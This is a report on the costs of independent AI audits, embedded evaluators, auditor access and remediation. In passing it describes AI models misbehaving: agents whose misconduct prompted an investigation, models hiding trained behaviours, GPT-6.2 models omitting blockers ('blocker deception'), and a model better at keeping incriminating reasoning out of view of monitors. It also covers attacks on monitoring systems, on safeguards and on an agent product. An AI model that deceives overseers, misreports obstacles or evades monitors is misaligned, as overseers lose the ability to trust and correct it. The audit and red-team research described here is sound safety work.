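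The $400,000 probably overstates what the work cost OpenAI. List prices normally include a profit margin and a share of the model's development cost, and neither is an extra cost when the developer gives usage away. If OpenAI had idle machines, its extra cost was mostly electricity. If the machines were full, the investigators displaced paying customers or OpenAI's own research, and the true cost was closer to list price. An outside auditor who had to buy the same usage would have paid about the full amount, assuming OpenAI would sell access without the filters at all.

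The figure also leaves out salaries. METR has not published what the three investigators cost, so this is only an illustration. If an experienced evaluator costs $300,000 a year, including overheads, and works 230 days, each day costs about $1,300. Three people working full time for the four weeks between the agreement and publication would cost about $78,000, a fifth of the value of the credits. Computing was probably the largest expense in this engagement, which would be unusual in a financial audit.

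METR could work without a fee because it has other funding. METR's *Updates* reports around $71 million in new funding commitments in the six months to mid-August 2026, for all its work, not only investigations. An auditor without such funding would have to charge the developer for those salaries.

### From six days to a full audit

At $67,000 a day, a 60-day investigation would use about $4 million in credits. That assumes evaluators use the same amount of computing every day, which is unlikely, since they would spend some days on interviews and writing. But a longer investigation would probably include more demanding experiments. Searching the training data or rerunning the models many times could take more computing than reading transcripts, and retraining a large model without part of its data could cost more than the rest of the investigation.

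Secondhand reports say METR estimated that a rigorous two-month investigation would cost more than $10 million. This would be at least $167,000 a day, two and a half times the daily rate at OpenAI. The estimate is unconfirmed and it is unclear what it includes, so it is a much weaker basis for a budget than the $400,000 figure, which comes from the people who used the credits. If the estimate is roughly right, most of the difference would have to be computing, because even 20 evaluators at the assumed $300,000 a year would cost only $1 million over two months.

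Neither figure is the price of an AAL-2 audit, which Brundage and colleagues put at around $1 million or more in January 2026. Wijk and colleagues spent six days on one incident and left out governance, which an AAL-2 audit includes. They also studied that incident in more depth than an AAL-2 auditor would study most subjects, because they had nearly all the relevant transcripts rather than a sample.

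The comparison does suggest the January estimate could be low for some audits. Six days of credits came to 40 percent of $1 million. If an AAL-2 auditor found a serious incident during the year and had to investigate it in the same way, computing alone could use up much of the budget. Any reserve for unexpected findings would therefore need to cover computing as well as the auditor's hours.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

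Since September 2026, the largest developers have been promising to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer for weeks or months with access close to that of an employee. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research, which specialises in testing whether models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident because the problem arose much earlier in development. If so, evaluators need to be present while the developer trains and uses its models, and the developer has to pay for access over that whole time.

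The first engagements were short. METR lists a three-week exercise at Anthropic, published in March 2026, in which one of its employees attacked part of the company's system for monitoring its internal agents. In October METR published a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, carried out by one of its employees and one from Redwood Research. Both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities.

Anthropic announced a larger arrangement on 15 October. It brought six METR employees into its offices and gave them workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, responded that access matters, but so do the evaluators' expertise and the repeatability of their tests.

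OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. Apollo's is the best documented. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work within OpenAI for four months and examine whether models try to undermine their developers' control during training, testing and internal use. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's list of what it will provide for the first stage: selected models and training checkpoints, relevant training data and test results, monitoring systems, researchers who can explain them, and the tools and computing for independent tests. METR's first assessment covers misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far (training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions),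 and METR sets its own priorities within that run.

The table gives the evaluators' estimated staff cost for four engagements, at the assumed $1,300 a day. It excludes computing costs and everything the developer spends. For the Hugging Face investigation, it covers only the days on site.

| Engagement | People and time | Working days | Staff cost at $1,300 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's test of Anthropic's monitoring | 1 person, 3 weeks | 15 | $20,000 |
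| Hugging Face investigation at OpenAI | 3 people, 6 days | 18 | $23,000 |
| METR and Redwood's test of OpenAI's monitoring | 2 people, 3 weeks | 30 | $39,000 |
| Apollo's pilot at OpenAI | 6 people, 4 months | 460 | $600,000 |

The six METR employees at Anthropic would cost about $150,000 a month at the same rate. For Apollo's pilot, computing could easily cost more than salaries. If the team used credits at the Hugging Face rate on just one day a week, it would use about $1.1 million in credits over the four months, bringing the pilot's total cost to $1.7 million. That is more than the $1 million starting point for an AAL-2 audit, and the pilot covers only one kind of risk at one company.

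"Embedded" evaluators may also have less access than the term suggests. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI developers, welcomes OpenAI's choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of chief executive Sam Altman's 12 September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI gives assessors "some of the same internal resources" that its researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. Apollo also describes its access as scoped. A buyer comparing quotes for embedded work should ask which systems the evaluators can open without requesting access, since every request takes time on both sides.

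A developer can also get an outside opinion while giving reviewers almost no access. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Such a review must cost far less than a four-month stay, but the reviewers have to trust most of the developer's factual statements.

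### Costs that nobody invoices

These engagements also take up the developer's staff time. At OpenAI, employees assembled two successive sets of transcripts, retrieved exact times for 20 of the agents' actions so that the investigators could check their own reconstruction, and answered questions while OpenAI's own investigation was still under way. One researcher helped the investigators examine about 18.8 million further entries outside the data they worked with directly.

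Equipment is a more predictable expense. A company laptop and a desk cost little compared with an evaluator's salary, but someone has to set up the accounts, decide which systems the evaluators can open, record what they do and remove their access afterwards. If the evaluators may see model weights or customers' data, the developer may want a separate room or an employee to accompany them. An employee who accompanied them full time for a four-month engagement would add about $100,000 at the salary assumed above.

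The evaluator has to protect what it learns and the credits it receives. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its keys for using public models and consumed a substantial amount of credits. In May attackers probed its systems and tried, without success, to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses, brought in security consultants and increased its spending on security. An auditor with several frontier developers as clients would be an attractive target and would presumably cover its security costs through its fees.

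Lawyers have to negotiate the contract, including confidentiality, data handling and the right to publish, but later rounds can reuse most of the terms. Developers gave METR their most capable internal models, with unedited reasoning, and a wide range of non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR designed the exercise to assess companies periodically, regardless of their release dates. A developer can therefore prepare the same accounts and documents for each round, but will have to update them as its systems change.

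A contract may also restrict an evaluator's work for competitors, which developers have reason to want when the evaluator has seen their unreleased models. But METR has agreements with both OpenAI and Anthropic, and few organisations could replace it. If each developer demanded exclusivity, METR would have to drop a client or keep separate teams that could not share what they learned. Separate teams would cost more and would lose some of the benefit of comparing companies.

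No developer appears to have published what any of this costs. The missing figures include the hours of engineers, researchers and lawyers, secure equipment and supervision, the real cost of free credits, and the value of delayed work. A developer could easily measure staff hours by having people record their time on the audit, and should do so from the first round, because reconstructing those hours a year later would be guesswork.

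### Who controls what the evaluators publish

Before an evaluator publishes, the developer usually reviews the text. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. The investigators' private report included more than 100 excerpts of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the published version, citing intellectual property, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained the internal model. The investigators stated that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to their conclusions.

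Developers have good reasons for some control. Competitors could learn about training methods from unedited reasoning or train their own models on it, and attackers could use a description of an unrepaired weakness. A developer that expects to lose trade secrets may also refuse to invite investigators. Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that not wanting to discourage such invitations had affected their judgment calls in drafting and redaction, although they stood by their substantive conclusions.

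This admission is also good evidence that a developer can influence a report without deleting a line, if the evaluators hope to be invited back. Free credits may add to the pressure. METR uses the access and tokens it gets from companies for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so a developer that withdrew them would affect more than one project. METR is more independent than most auditors because it doesn't accept fees, but it still depends on the companies for access.

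Terms vary widely, even for the same evaluator. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review by Jurkovic and colleagues and to redact any part of it. It used neither right, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but one case is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat a damaging review. The reviewers began before Anthropic announced its new policy on independent evaluators, and they expect different terms in future. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings under the October arrangement.

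Apollo negotiated more detailed terms with OpenAI. As quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can make the refusal public. The attestation requirement protects OpenAI from a careless remark by one employee, but it also gives the company control over testimony that an auditor would normally be free to weigh. It also adds work, because Apollo has to find a second source for anything OpenAI won't confirm.

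OpenAI can also ask Apollo to redact the evidence behind a conclusion while leaving the conclusion in place. This is normal in ordinary audits, since readers of a financial audit never see the working papers. Cotra, one of the three investigators at OpenAI, thinks AI is not ready for that kind of trust. In her personal essay *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she points out that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that companies don't make standardised claims that auditors could cleanly verify. Her argument is strong for this kind of risk, because two competent evaluators could read the same transcripts and disagree. It is weaker for questions such as whether a developer filed a required report on time, where readers can reasonably accept the auditor's word.

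The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter dated 18 September with more than 100 signatories, proposes a compromise. Evaluators would keep full editorial control and could speak directly to the company's board. Developers could redact only for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety. Under these conditions, OpenAI could still have withheld some of the agents' reasoning as intellectual property, but it could not have had a general right to remove anything non-public.

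Under the letter's other conditions, developers should not own or govern the evaluators, have other significant commercial business with them, or make any payment depend on the findings. Evaluators should have the same access as highly privileged employees, with exceptions for data belonging to customers and other third parties. They should also be protected from retaliatory lawsuits and keep their funding after an unflattering report. Goodfire's agreement with OpenAI would be hard to fit into these rules. The work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks like contract work. It may be useful to OpenAI, but a budget should probably list it under internal safety work, not as part of an independent audit.

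Several signatories run organisations that evaluate or certify AI, so they would gain from wider access, though the letter would also limit the business they could do with developers. The signatories want each developer to embed several organisations with different expertise, which would raise costs because each would need contracts, accounts and staff time. Standard terms would offset some of this. The letter points to AEF-1, a set of conditions that some evaluators have begun to adopt, and a developer that accepted it for every evaluator would have much less to negotiate with later evaluators than with the first. A short list of permitted redactions would also limit the time lawyers on both sides spend on each report.

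## Evaluator access: experiments on what access, data and compute buy

A developer spends staff time and accepts some risk when it lets an auditor see inside a model. It could avoid much of this if more queries or computing power gave the auditor equally good results. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested this on three audit tasks in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* and got a different answer for each.

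### How the experiment works

The researchers first choose something an auditor might want to measure, such as whether a reply is a lie, and a score for how well the auditor measures it. They then train a probe, a small neural network that makes the measurement in the auditor's place, using whatever the auditor is allowed to see. They already know the right answers, so they can train the probe on some examples and score it on others.

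Next they vary access, data and compute. Access starts with the model's final output, then adds its raw scores or probabilities, then its hidden layers (the stages of calculation between input and output), beginning with the one nearest the output. Data is the number of queries or transcripts, and compute is the number of adjustable parameters in the probe. They train the probe 64 times for every combination, with different random choices each time.

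| Task | Models audited | Data | Probe size (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 500 to 200,000 |
| Spot manipulated responses | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 500 to 100,000 |
| Spot lies | 4 language models | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

Finally, they draw lines through the combinations that give the same score, like contour lines on a map. If one line includes both "hidden layers and 100 transcripts" and "no hidden layers and 3,000 transcripts", an auditor without access to the hidden layers can get the same score by using 3,000 transcripts instead of 100. If no number of transcripts gives that score without the hidden layers, more data can't replace access. The scores are lower bounds, because a better method might achieve more with the same resources.

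### Fairness gaps: queries matter most

The fairness gap is the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. If it approves 40 percent of one group and 30 percent of the other, the gap is 0.10. With a reasonably large probe, increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. More access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

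Access matters little here because the gap is defined by the outputs, which the auditor already has. The auditor mainly needs enough of them. If the auditor simply counts approvals and each group's true approval rate is about half, 50 queries per group give a standard error of about 0.10 for the gap. Reducing that to 0.01 takes 5,000 queries per group, a hundred times as many.

Better methods can reduce that number. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, chose each query based on earlier answers and needed about a tenth as many as ordinary sampling when auditing language models for bias. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) gives a theoretical result for auditors who can control the random choices of the program that generates the data. If *g* is the size of the discrepancy the audit must detect, these auditors need a number of calls proportional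 to 1/*g*, while auditors without special access need a number of fresh samples proportional to 1/*g*². For a *g* of 0.01, ignoring constants, that is 100 calls instead of 10,000 samples. Alternatively, the developer can run its model once on a large public sample, and each later auditor can check the claimed results with about 1/*g* evaluations, which would suit a recurring audit.

*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) reports substantial bias in models that looked almost unbiased in black-box tests. The method changes how a model represents a concept internally and measures the effect on its predictions. An auditor may therefore need internal access to test whether a model relies on a concept, even though measuring a gap in outputs does not require it.

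### Manipulated responses: access is decisive

In the second task, a dishonest developer receives the auditor's query but returns the model's response to a different one. For example, if the auditor sends a loan application that the model rejects, the developer might return the model's approval of a similar application. Goyal and colleagues chose each substitute query to reverse the model's prediction with about the same confidence.

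They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection. With only the final prediction, AUROC stayed at about 0.5 regardless of the number of queries or the size of the probe, because the word "approved" doesn't reveal which application produced it. On average, the raw score added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. The layer nearest the input probably helps because it keeps details of the input that later layers discard. Going beyond about 100 queries per model helped little.

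The result depends on how carefully the developer cheats. When the researchers picked substitutes without matching the model's confidence, the raw score alone was enough to detect them almost perfectly. An auditor who can run the weights on a trusted machine can more simply repeat the query and compare the answers. If the developer controls everything the auditor sees, extra queries can't make up for the lack of access.

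### Lies: an exchange rate

The third task used four open language models: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B (the numbers are billions of parameters). The transcripts, just over 5,000 per model, came from an existing dataset, Liars' Bench. A user asks whether a simple statement is true, such as "Bishkek is a name of a city", and hidden instructions tell the model either to be truthful or to deceive.

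Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Going from 100 to 3,000 transcripts added about 0.17 without hidden layers but only about 0.06 with them. The table shows how data trades off against access to that one layer, using the largest probe. "No hidden layers" means the probe used only the reply text and a summary of the model's word probabilities.

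| Model | AUROC: 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layers | AUROC: 100 transcripts, one hidden layer | Transcripts with one layer that match 3,000 without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 27B | 0.932 | 0.930 | About 100 |
| Mistral 24B | 0.883 | 0.849 | About 180 |
| Llama 70B | 0.915 | 0.936 | Fewer than 100 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.884 | 0.983 | Fewer than 100 |

For Gemma, access to one layer replaces about 2,900 transcripts. If a person labels each transcript for $5, that access is worth about $14,500 to the auditor. A developer that would spend $50,000 arranging it would do better to pay for more transcripts. If software labels them for five cents each, the access is worth only about $145. For Qwen, even 3,000 transcripts without layer access give a much lower score than 100 transcripts with it.

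These rates are rough. Each model's training transcripts covered only about 300 to 330 different statements, so the larger samples mostly repeated them, and a more varied set of 3,000 transcripts might have closed some of the gap. The probe also received the text as compressed word counts and could not look anything up, whereas a person with an encyclopedia could catch the lie about Bishkek from the reply alone. The experiment therefore probably understates what a competent auditor can do without access to hidden layers, at least for lies about checkable facts.

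### Unseen kinds of lie

Goyal and colleagues then tested the same probes on three kinds of lie that were not in the training data. In the first, the model falsely denies knowing an answer after a user mentions a harmful purpose. In the second, it deliberately picks the wrong multiple-choice option, and in the third, it misdescribes its own character. With full access and the most data, the probes' average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on to 0.67 on the new kinds.

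Qwen's probe still scored 0.87 on false denials of knowledge, but on the multiple-choice lies the probes for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than guessing. Those two models' probes had scored higher, 0.57 and 0.56, when they used word probabilities and no hidden layers. Adding training transcripts lowered the scores of probes that used hidden layers by 0.015 to 0.028 on average on new lies, while making the probe 25 times larger raised the score by 0.03.

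The likely reason is that every lie in the training data followed an instruction to deceive. The probe may have learned to recognise signs of that instruction, which are absent when a model lies for another reason. More access and more data of the same kind would then fit the probe more closely to the wrong signal. An auditor who reuses a lie detector each year should budget for new labelled examples of different kinds of lie, and not treat a score of 0.99 on old examples as evidence of how the detector will perform on new ones.

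### What the experiment leaves out

"Compute" in this study means the size of the probe, which has no dollar price. Larger probes help little with lies, but an auditor may still need a large computing budget for other work. METR's roughly $400,000 of credits at OpenAI, for example, mostly paid for AI agents to read transcripts.

Processing hidden layers appears cheap once someone has access, judging by the study's computing figures. Extracting them from all 5,432 Llama transcripts took 1.2 GPU-hours (hours of work by one specialised processor), which would cost $6 even at $5 an hour. The researchers could do this because the weights are public. If the weights were secret, the developer would also have to pay for the contract, secure equipment and staff time, none of which the experiment measures.

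An auditor also can't repeat the experiment during an audit to find the cheapest combination of access, data and compute, because it requires every level of access from the start and a large set of cases with known answers. Goyal and colleagues intend it for researchers, whose results could then guide regulators and contracts. Two of their three tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs, and the third covered one kind of audit, so the general pattern is more useful than the specific trade-offs they measured.

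### Tests with more capable auditors

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on a current frontier model, but two other studies from 2026 replaced the small probe with an AI agent that plans its own investigation.

In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) used OpenAI's frontier model GPT-6 Astra as the auditor. They trained eight models to predict outcomes for stroke patients, then made 24 copies with one planted flaw each, such as underestimating the risk for a subgroup. The auditor could only request predictions and do calculations. It found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs, and the median run took 16 minutes. Seeing the weights barely helped it describe the two neural networks tested that way. Its descriptions explained 95.1 percent of the variation in their predictions with the weights and 94.7 percent without them.

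However, 60 percent of the 1,089 problem reports that could be checked were wrong. Most of the failed reports described real features of the model that were too small to count, but 15 percent of the 1,089 described something that was not there. A script written for the task, with no language model, found all 24 flaws, although the people who wrote it knew what kinds of flaw to look for.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, and to avoid admitting it. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, investigated them with 13 sets of tools. With ordinary chat, it identified the behaviour in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0 percent by having another model write many varied texts for the target model to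 continue. No white-box tool did as well, and one reduced the success rate to 22.3 percent.

This is good evidence that access helps little if the auditor can't use it well, but weaker evidence that auditors don't need access. The best tool hardly helped with the hardest targets, which had learned their behaviour from examples and been trained more strongly against confessing. The tool also bypasses the usual chat format, and many public interfaces don't allow that. In an earlier exercise that Goyal and colleagues cite, a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team with only API access did not.

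### What an automated check costs

Two studies give dollar figures for automated auditors. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) studied services that let customers fine-tune a developer's model on their own examples. Some customers could use these services to remove the model's safeguards. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 inspected the customer's data and compared the model before and after fine-tuning. Each audit took several minutes and cost about $1, compared with an average of $120 for the fine-tuning.

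At that price the agent caught 20.3 percent of malicious jobs while wrongly flagging 1 percent of harmless ones. With every available tool it caught 56.2 percent, at a higher cost that Egler and colleagues do not state. They also had another agent review ten of the basic audits and investigate further, which caught 50.7 percent. At about $1 per audit, this cost roughly $11 or more and caught two and a half times as many malicious jobs as a single basic audit, so here extra computing did improve the audit. Access to the data mattered even more. An agent that could only query the models caught 1.4 percent, while one that could only read the training data caught 23.1 percent. All these rates come from only 13 fine-tuned models.

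Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, used an agent to check test questions for faults such as unclear instructions or wrong answer keys. The check cost about $0.60 per task. Averages across six benchmarks ranged from $0.40 to $0.80, or $200 to $400 for a benchmark of 500 tasks. The agent found major faults in 42.2 percent of the safety and alignment tasks it checked, so an auditor who plans to reuse published tests has reason to pay for this check. Human reviewers examined a sample of 56 major findings and agreed fully with 73 percent and at least partly with 91 percent. A more thorough version, which also reads records of past test runs, found 14 of 21 faults that one benchmark's maintainers had fixed independently.

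Both figures cover only the model usage for one narrow check, after researchers had built the tool and obtained all the files it needed. They leave out other audit costs, including scoping, contracts, interviews, the report and deciding which alarms are real.

Reviewing the alerts can easily cost more than the audit itself. Suppose a developer runs the $1 audit on 10,000 fine-tuning jobs, of which 100 are malicious. The audits cost $10,000, catch about 20 of the malicious jobs, miss about 80 and raise about 99 false alarms. If an employee who costs $1,300 a day spends an hour on each of the 119 alerts, the review costs about $19,000.

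## Remediation: the record of what happened after faults were found

After an auditor confirms a fault, the developer has to repair it and usually pays for the repair in addition to the auditor's fee. Only the developer can change its code, retrain its models or give its staff new rules, and nobody can price a repair until the fault is known.

The repair can cost more than the audit. Suppose a $500,000 audit, which is within the estimated range for AAL-1, shows that a product needs another safety filter, and the filter adds 1 percent to the computing needed to run the product. If the developer spends $50 million a year on that computing, the filter costs $500,000, as much as the audit, for every year it runs.

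### Four kinds of fix

Developers rarely publish how long repairs take, so the labour and delays in this table are rough judgements.

| Kind of fix | Labour | Delay | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed instructions or settings | A few engineers for hours or days | Hours to days | Very low |
| Added filter or monitor | Engineers to build it, then staff to review its alerts | Days to adjust an existing one, weeks or months for a new one | Extra computing on every request it checks |
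| Retraining | Researchers, new training data and wide retesting | Weeks to months, often until the next release | Usually little |
| Changed company procedures | Managers, lawyers and security staff | Days to write, longer for staff to adopt | Staff time and waiting whenever the procedure applies |

In November 2026, OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, to address a fault in its GPT-6.2 models. In two of the company's own tests, the models omitted obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception". According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the added instructions substantially reduce these omissions.

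This kind of fix is cheap to run. If a developer adds 200 tokens of instructions to each of a million requests a day, at an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, the extra text costs $200 a day, or $73,000 a year. But the model still has the underlying tendency, and a customer who builds a different product on it doesn't get the Codex instructions.

Retraining can change the tendency itself, but it is slower and can have side effects. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, describes changes to the early training data and to how the model's behaviour was graded in later training. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, the new model was flagged for serious misaligned behaviour about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. It was also better at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to reveal incriminating information in it, which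 makes the model harder to monitor. A developer that retrains a model to fix one fault therefore has to repeat many tests unrelated to that fault.

If a fix has to wait for the next model, the release schedule determines the delay. OpenAI published the GPT-6.2 system card 75 days after the GPT-6 Astra overview. A developer with a similar schedule could leave a fault in place for two and a half months or pay for a temporary filter.

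The costs of changed procedures are harder to see. By September, OpenAI had introduced stricter isolation, encryption of saved model versions, and an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before staff can use it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* reports that AI systems now triage almost all initial security alerts at the company, while people still make the high-impact decisions. A compulsory evaluation uses some computing, but the delay may matter more. If the evaluation takes two days and a developer runs it on 20 models a year, researchers wait a total of 40 days a year for models they could otherwise have used.

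### What filters and monitors cost to run

Anthropic has published the most useful measurements. Its constitutional classifiers are models trained to recognise and block harmful exchanges, particularly about weapons. The first paper on them, from January 2025, reported that they added 23.7 percent to the computing needed to run the model they protect and raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

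A second version, published in January 2026, reduced the extra computing to about 1 percent. A small probe reads the model's internal activations to screen every exchange, and a larger classifier examines only the suspicious ones. For a developer that spends $100 million a year running its models, the extra computing would cost about $1 million, compared with $23.7 million for the first version. The second version also refused only about 500 of every million ordinary requests, while the first caused about 3,800 extra refusals per million. Some refusals block harmless requests, which annoys paying customers.

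These figures do not apply to every safeguard. A filter for weapons questions can clear most traffic with a quick check, but a monitor for misaligned behaviour may have to process a long series of actions and the reasoning behind them. OpenAI added such monitoring to all external use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools, and acknowledges a "significant compute cost" but gives no figure. A budget for this kind of monitor should not assume 1 percent.

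The Anthropic figures also exclude the labour of building and updating the classifiers and handling their alerts, but they show that a developer can pay much less for a safeguard after a year of engineering. A finance officer should therefore treat the first year's running cost as a starting point and ask for a new measurement at each audit.

### How quickly OpenAI fixed faults that governments found

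In the quickest documented repair, OpenAI fixed two security faults in ChatGPT Agent, a product that performs tasks on a computer for its user, within one business day after they were reported. The repair followed a joint search for such faults in July 2025 by OpenAI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the two faults could, under certain conditions, have let a skilled attacker take control of the agent's session.

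CAISI's experts did much of the difficult work before that day began. They had early access to the product and at first thought the faults were useless to an attacker. After further analysis, they combined the faults with a way of manipulating the AI itself, in an attack that worked about half the time. The demonstration presumably helped OpenAI see how urgent the problem was and where to fix it. If an auditor delivers a vague finding, the developer's staff have to do that analysis themselves, and its cost moves from the audit fee to the remediation budget.

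The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), also a government body, had a longer engagement. From May 2025 it tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and the work continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The institute attacked prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute attacked them again. The two teams met about once a week. OpenAI also prepared test versions of its systems, some with certain protections switched off.

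UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some with product changes and to others by correcting how it enforced its policies or training its classifiers further. It does not give a repair time for each report, so the roughly three months cover the whole exercise, not a typical fix. OpenAI reports that UK AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger by the end. New attacks that worked against the full system needed sophisticated methods and set off many warnings while the testers developed them.

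Both engagements differ from a paid audit because the testers were government experts, the developer took part voluntarily, and OpenAI wrote the account. The UK AISI and NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, support the account's general outline but refer readers to the companies' own posts for the details. A repair within one business day is good evidence that a developer can fix an urgent, well-described security fault quickly, but it is a poor guide to how long the average finding takes to fix.

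### Staff hours and failed fixes

OpenAI's account leaves out the hours its engineers spent on repairs, the number of attempts each repair took, and whether any of the reported faults remained open. It mentions more than 5,000 hours of testing across three campaigns for its biological safeguards. At the assumed evaluator rate of $1,300 per eight-hour day, that testing would cost about $810,000. Readers can't work out the cost of the repairs from this figure, because a fault that takes a tester a month to find may take an engineer an hour to fix, or the reverse.

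The developer pays for every attempted fix, including those that fail. Suppose an attempt takes ten staff days, or $13,000, and has an even chance of working. The average repair needs two attempts and costs $26,000. If only one attempt in four works, the average rises to $52,000. Each attempt also needs its own retest.

Some direct evidence on failed repairs comes from ordinary software. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, asked two AI models, ChatGPT 5.5 and Opus 4.8, to repair six serious and complex software flaws. They varied the instructions, the tools and the accuracy of the information the models received. Few repairs met the study's criterion for success, which was to close every known way to exploit the flaw without wrongly changing what the program did.

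Many of the failed repairs looked convincing. Some closed only part of the vulnerability, and others added code that passed the tests without removing the cause. The study covered six difficult flaws, which do not represent everyday repairs, and stronger models released since then may do better. Mierczuk and colleagues' results still give developers good reason to keep experienced engineers in the process and to count their review time as remediation, even when an AI writes the fix.

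Published cases probably make remediation look easier than it is, because developers have more reason to announce a fault they fixed in a day than one that remained after three attempted repairs. An auditor could correct for this by asking for a log of when each fault was reported and the date, staff days and result of each attempted fix. After two or three rounds of auditing, the log would give the developer a much better basis for its budget than any public case.

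### Yearly audits that force a response

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires a response to an audit without prescribing every repair. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether they meet duties such as assessing risks to the public and handling complaints, then gives a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments, or a negative one.

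If the opinion is anything other than positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable. The company then has one month to adopt an audit implementation report. It can carry out the recommendations, or explain why it won't and describe what it will do instead. It must publish the audit and the implementation report within three months of receiving the audit. The Illinois Act requires a developer to publish the audit but not to respond to it.

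The first reports appeared in late 2024, and many of the overall opinions were negative. Under the detailed audit rules, a negative conclusion on any one obligation makes the overall opinion negative, so a company with a single badly documented process could receive the same overall result as one with a dozen serious failures. To estimate the cost of repairs, a reader has to read the conclusion on each obligation.

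The one-month deadline applies only to the plan. A company can promise within the month to rebuild a complaints system, but the work will probably take much longer. The following year's audit covers the same duties, so readers can check whether a negative conclusion has become positive. Such a change is decent evidence that the company did something the auditor accepted, though it may also reflect a new auditor, a different test or a clearer reading of the law.

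These audits are less useful for estimating costs. The Act requires an audit report to include the method, the findings and the opinion, among other things, but not the fee or the cost of carrying out the recommendations. Lawmakers who want to know what recurring AI audits cost could easily require both figures in the implementation report, where the company already has to describe its repairs.

### Finding can outrun fixing

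AI has made faults much cheaper to find, and Anthropic's Project Glasswing shows what can happen after they are found. Anthropic started the project in April 2026 to use its most capable models to find vulnerabilities in important software. Anthropic also scans open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, and keeps a public ledger of the results. Anthropic gave these totals on 2 November 2026.

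| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found by AI | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after outside review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without it | 3,225 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

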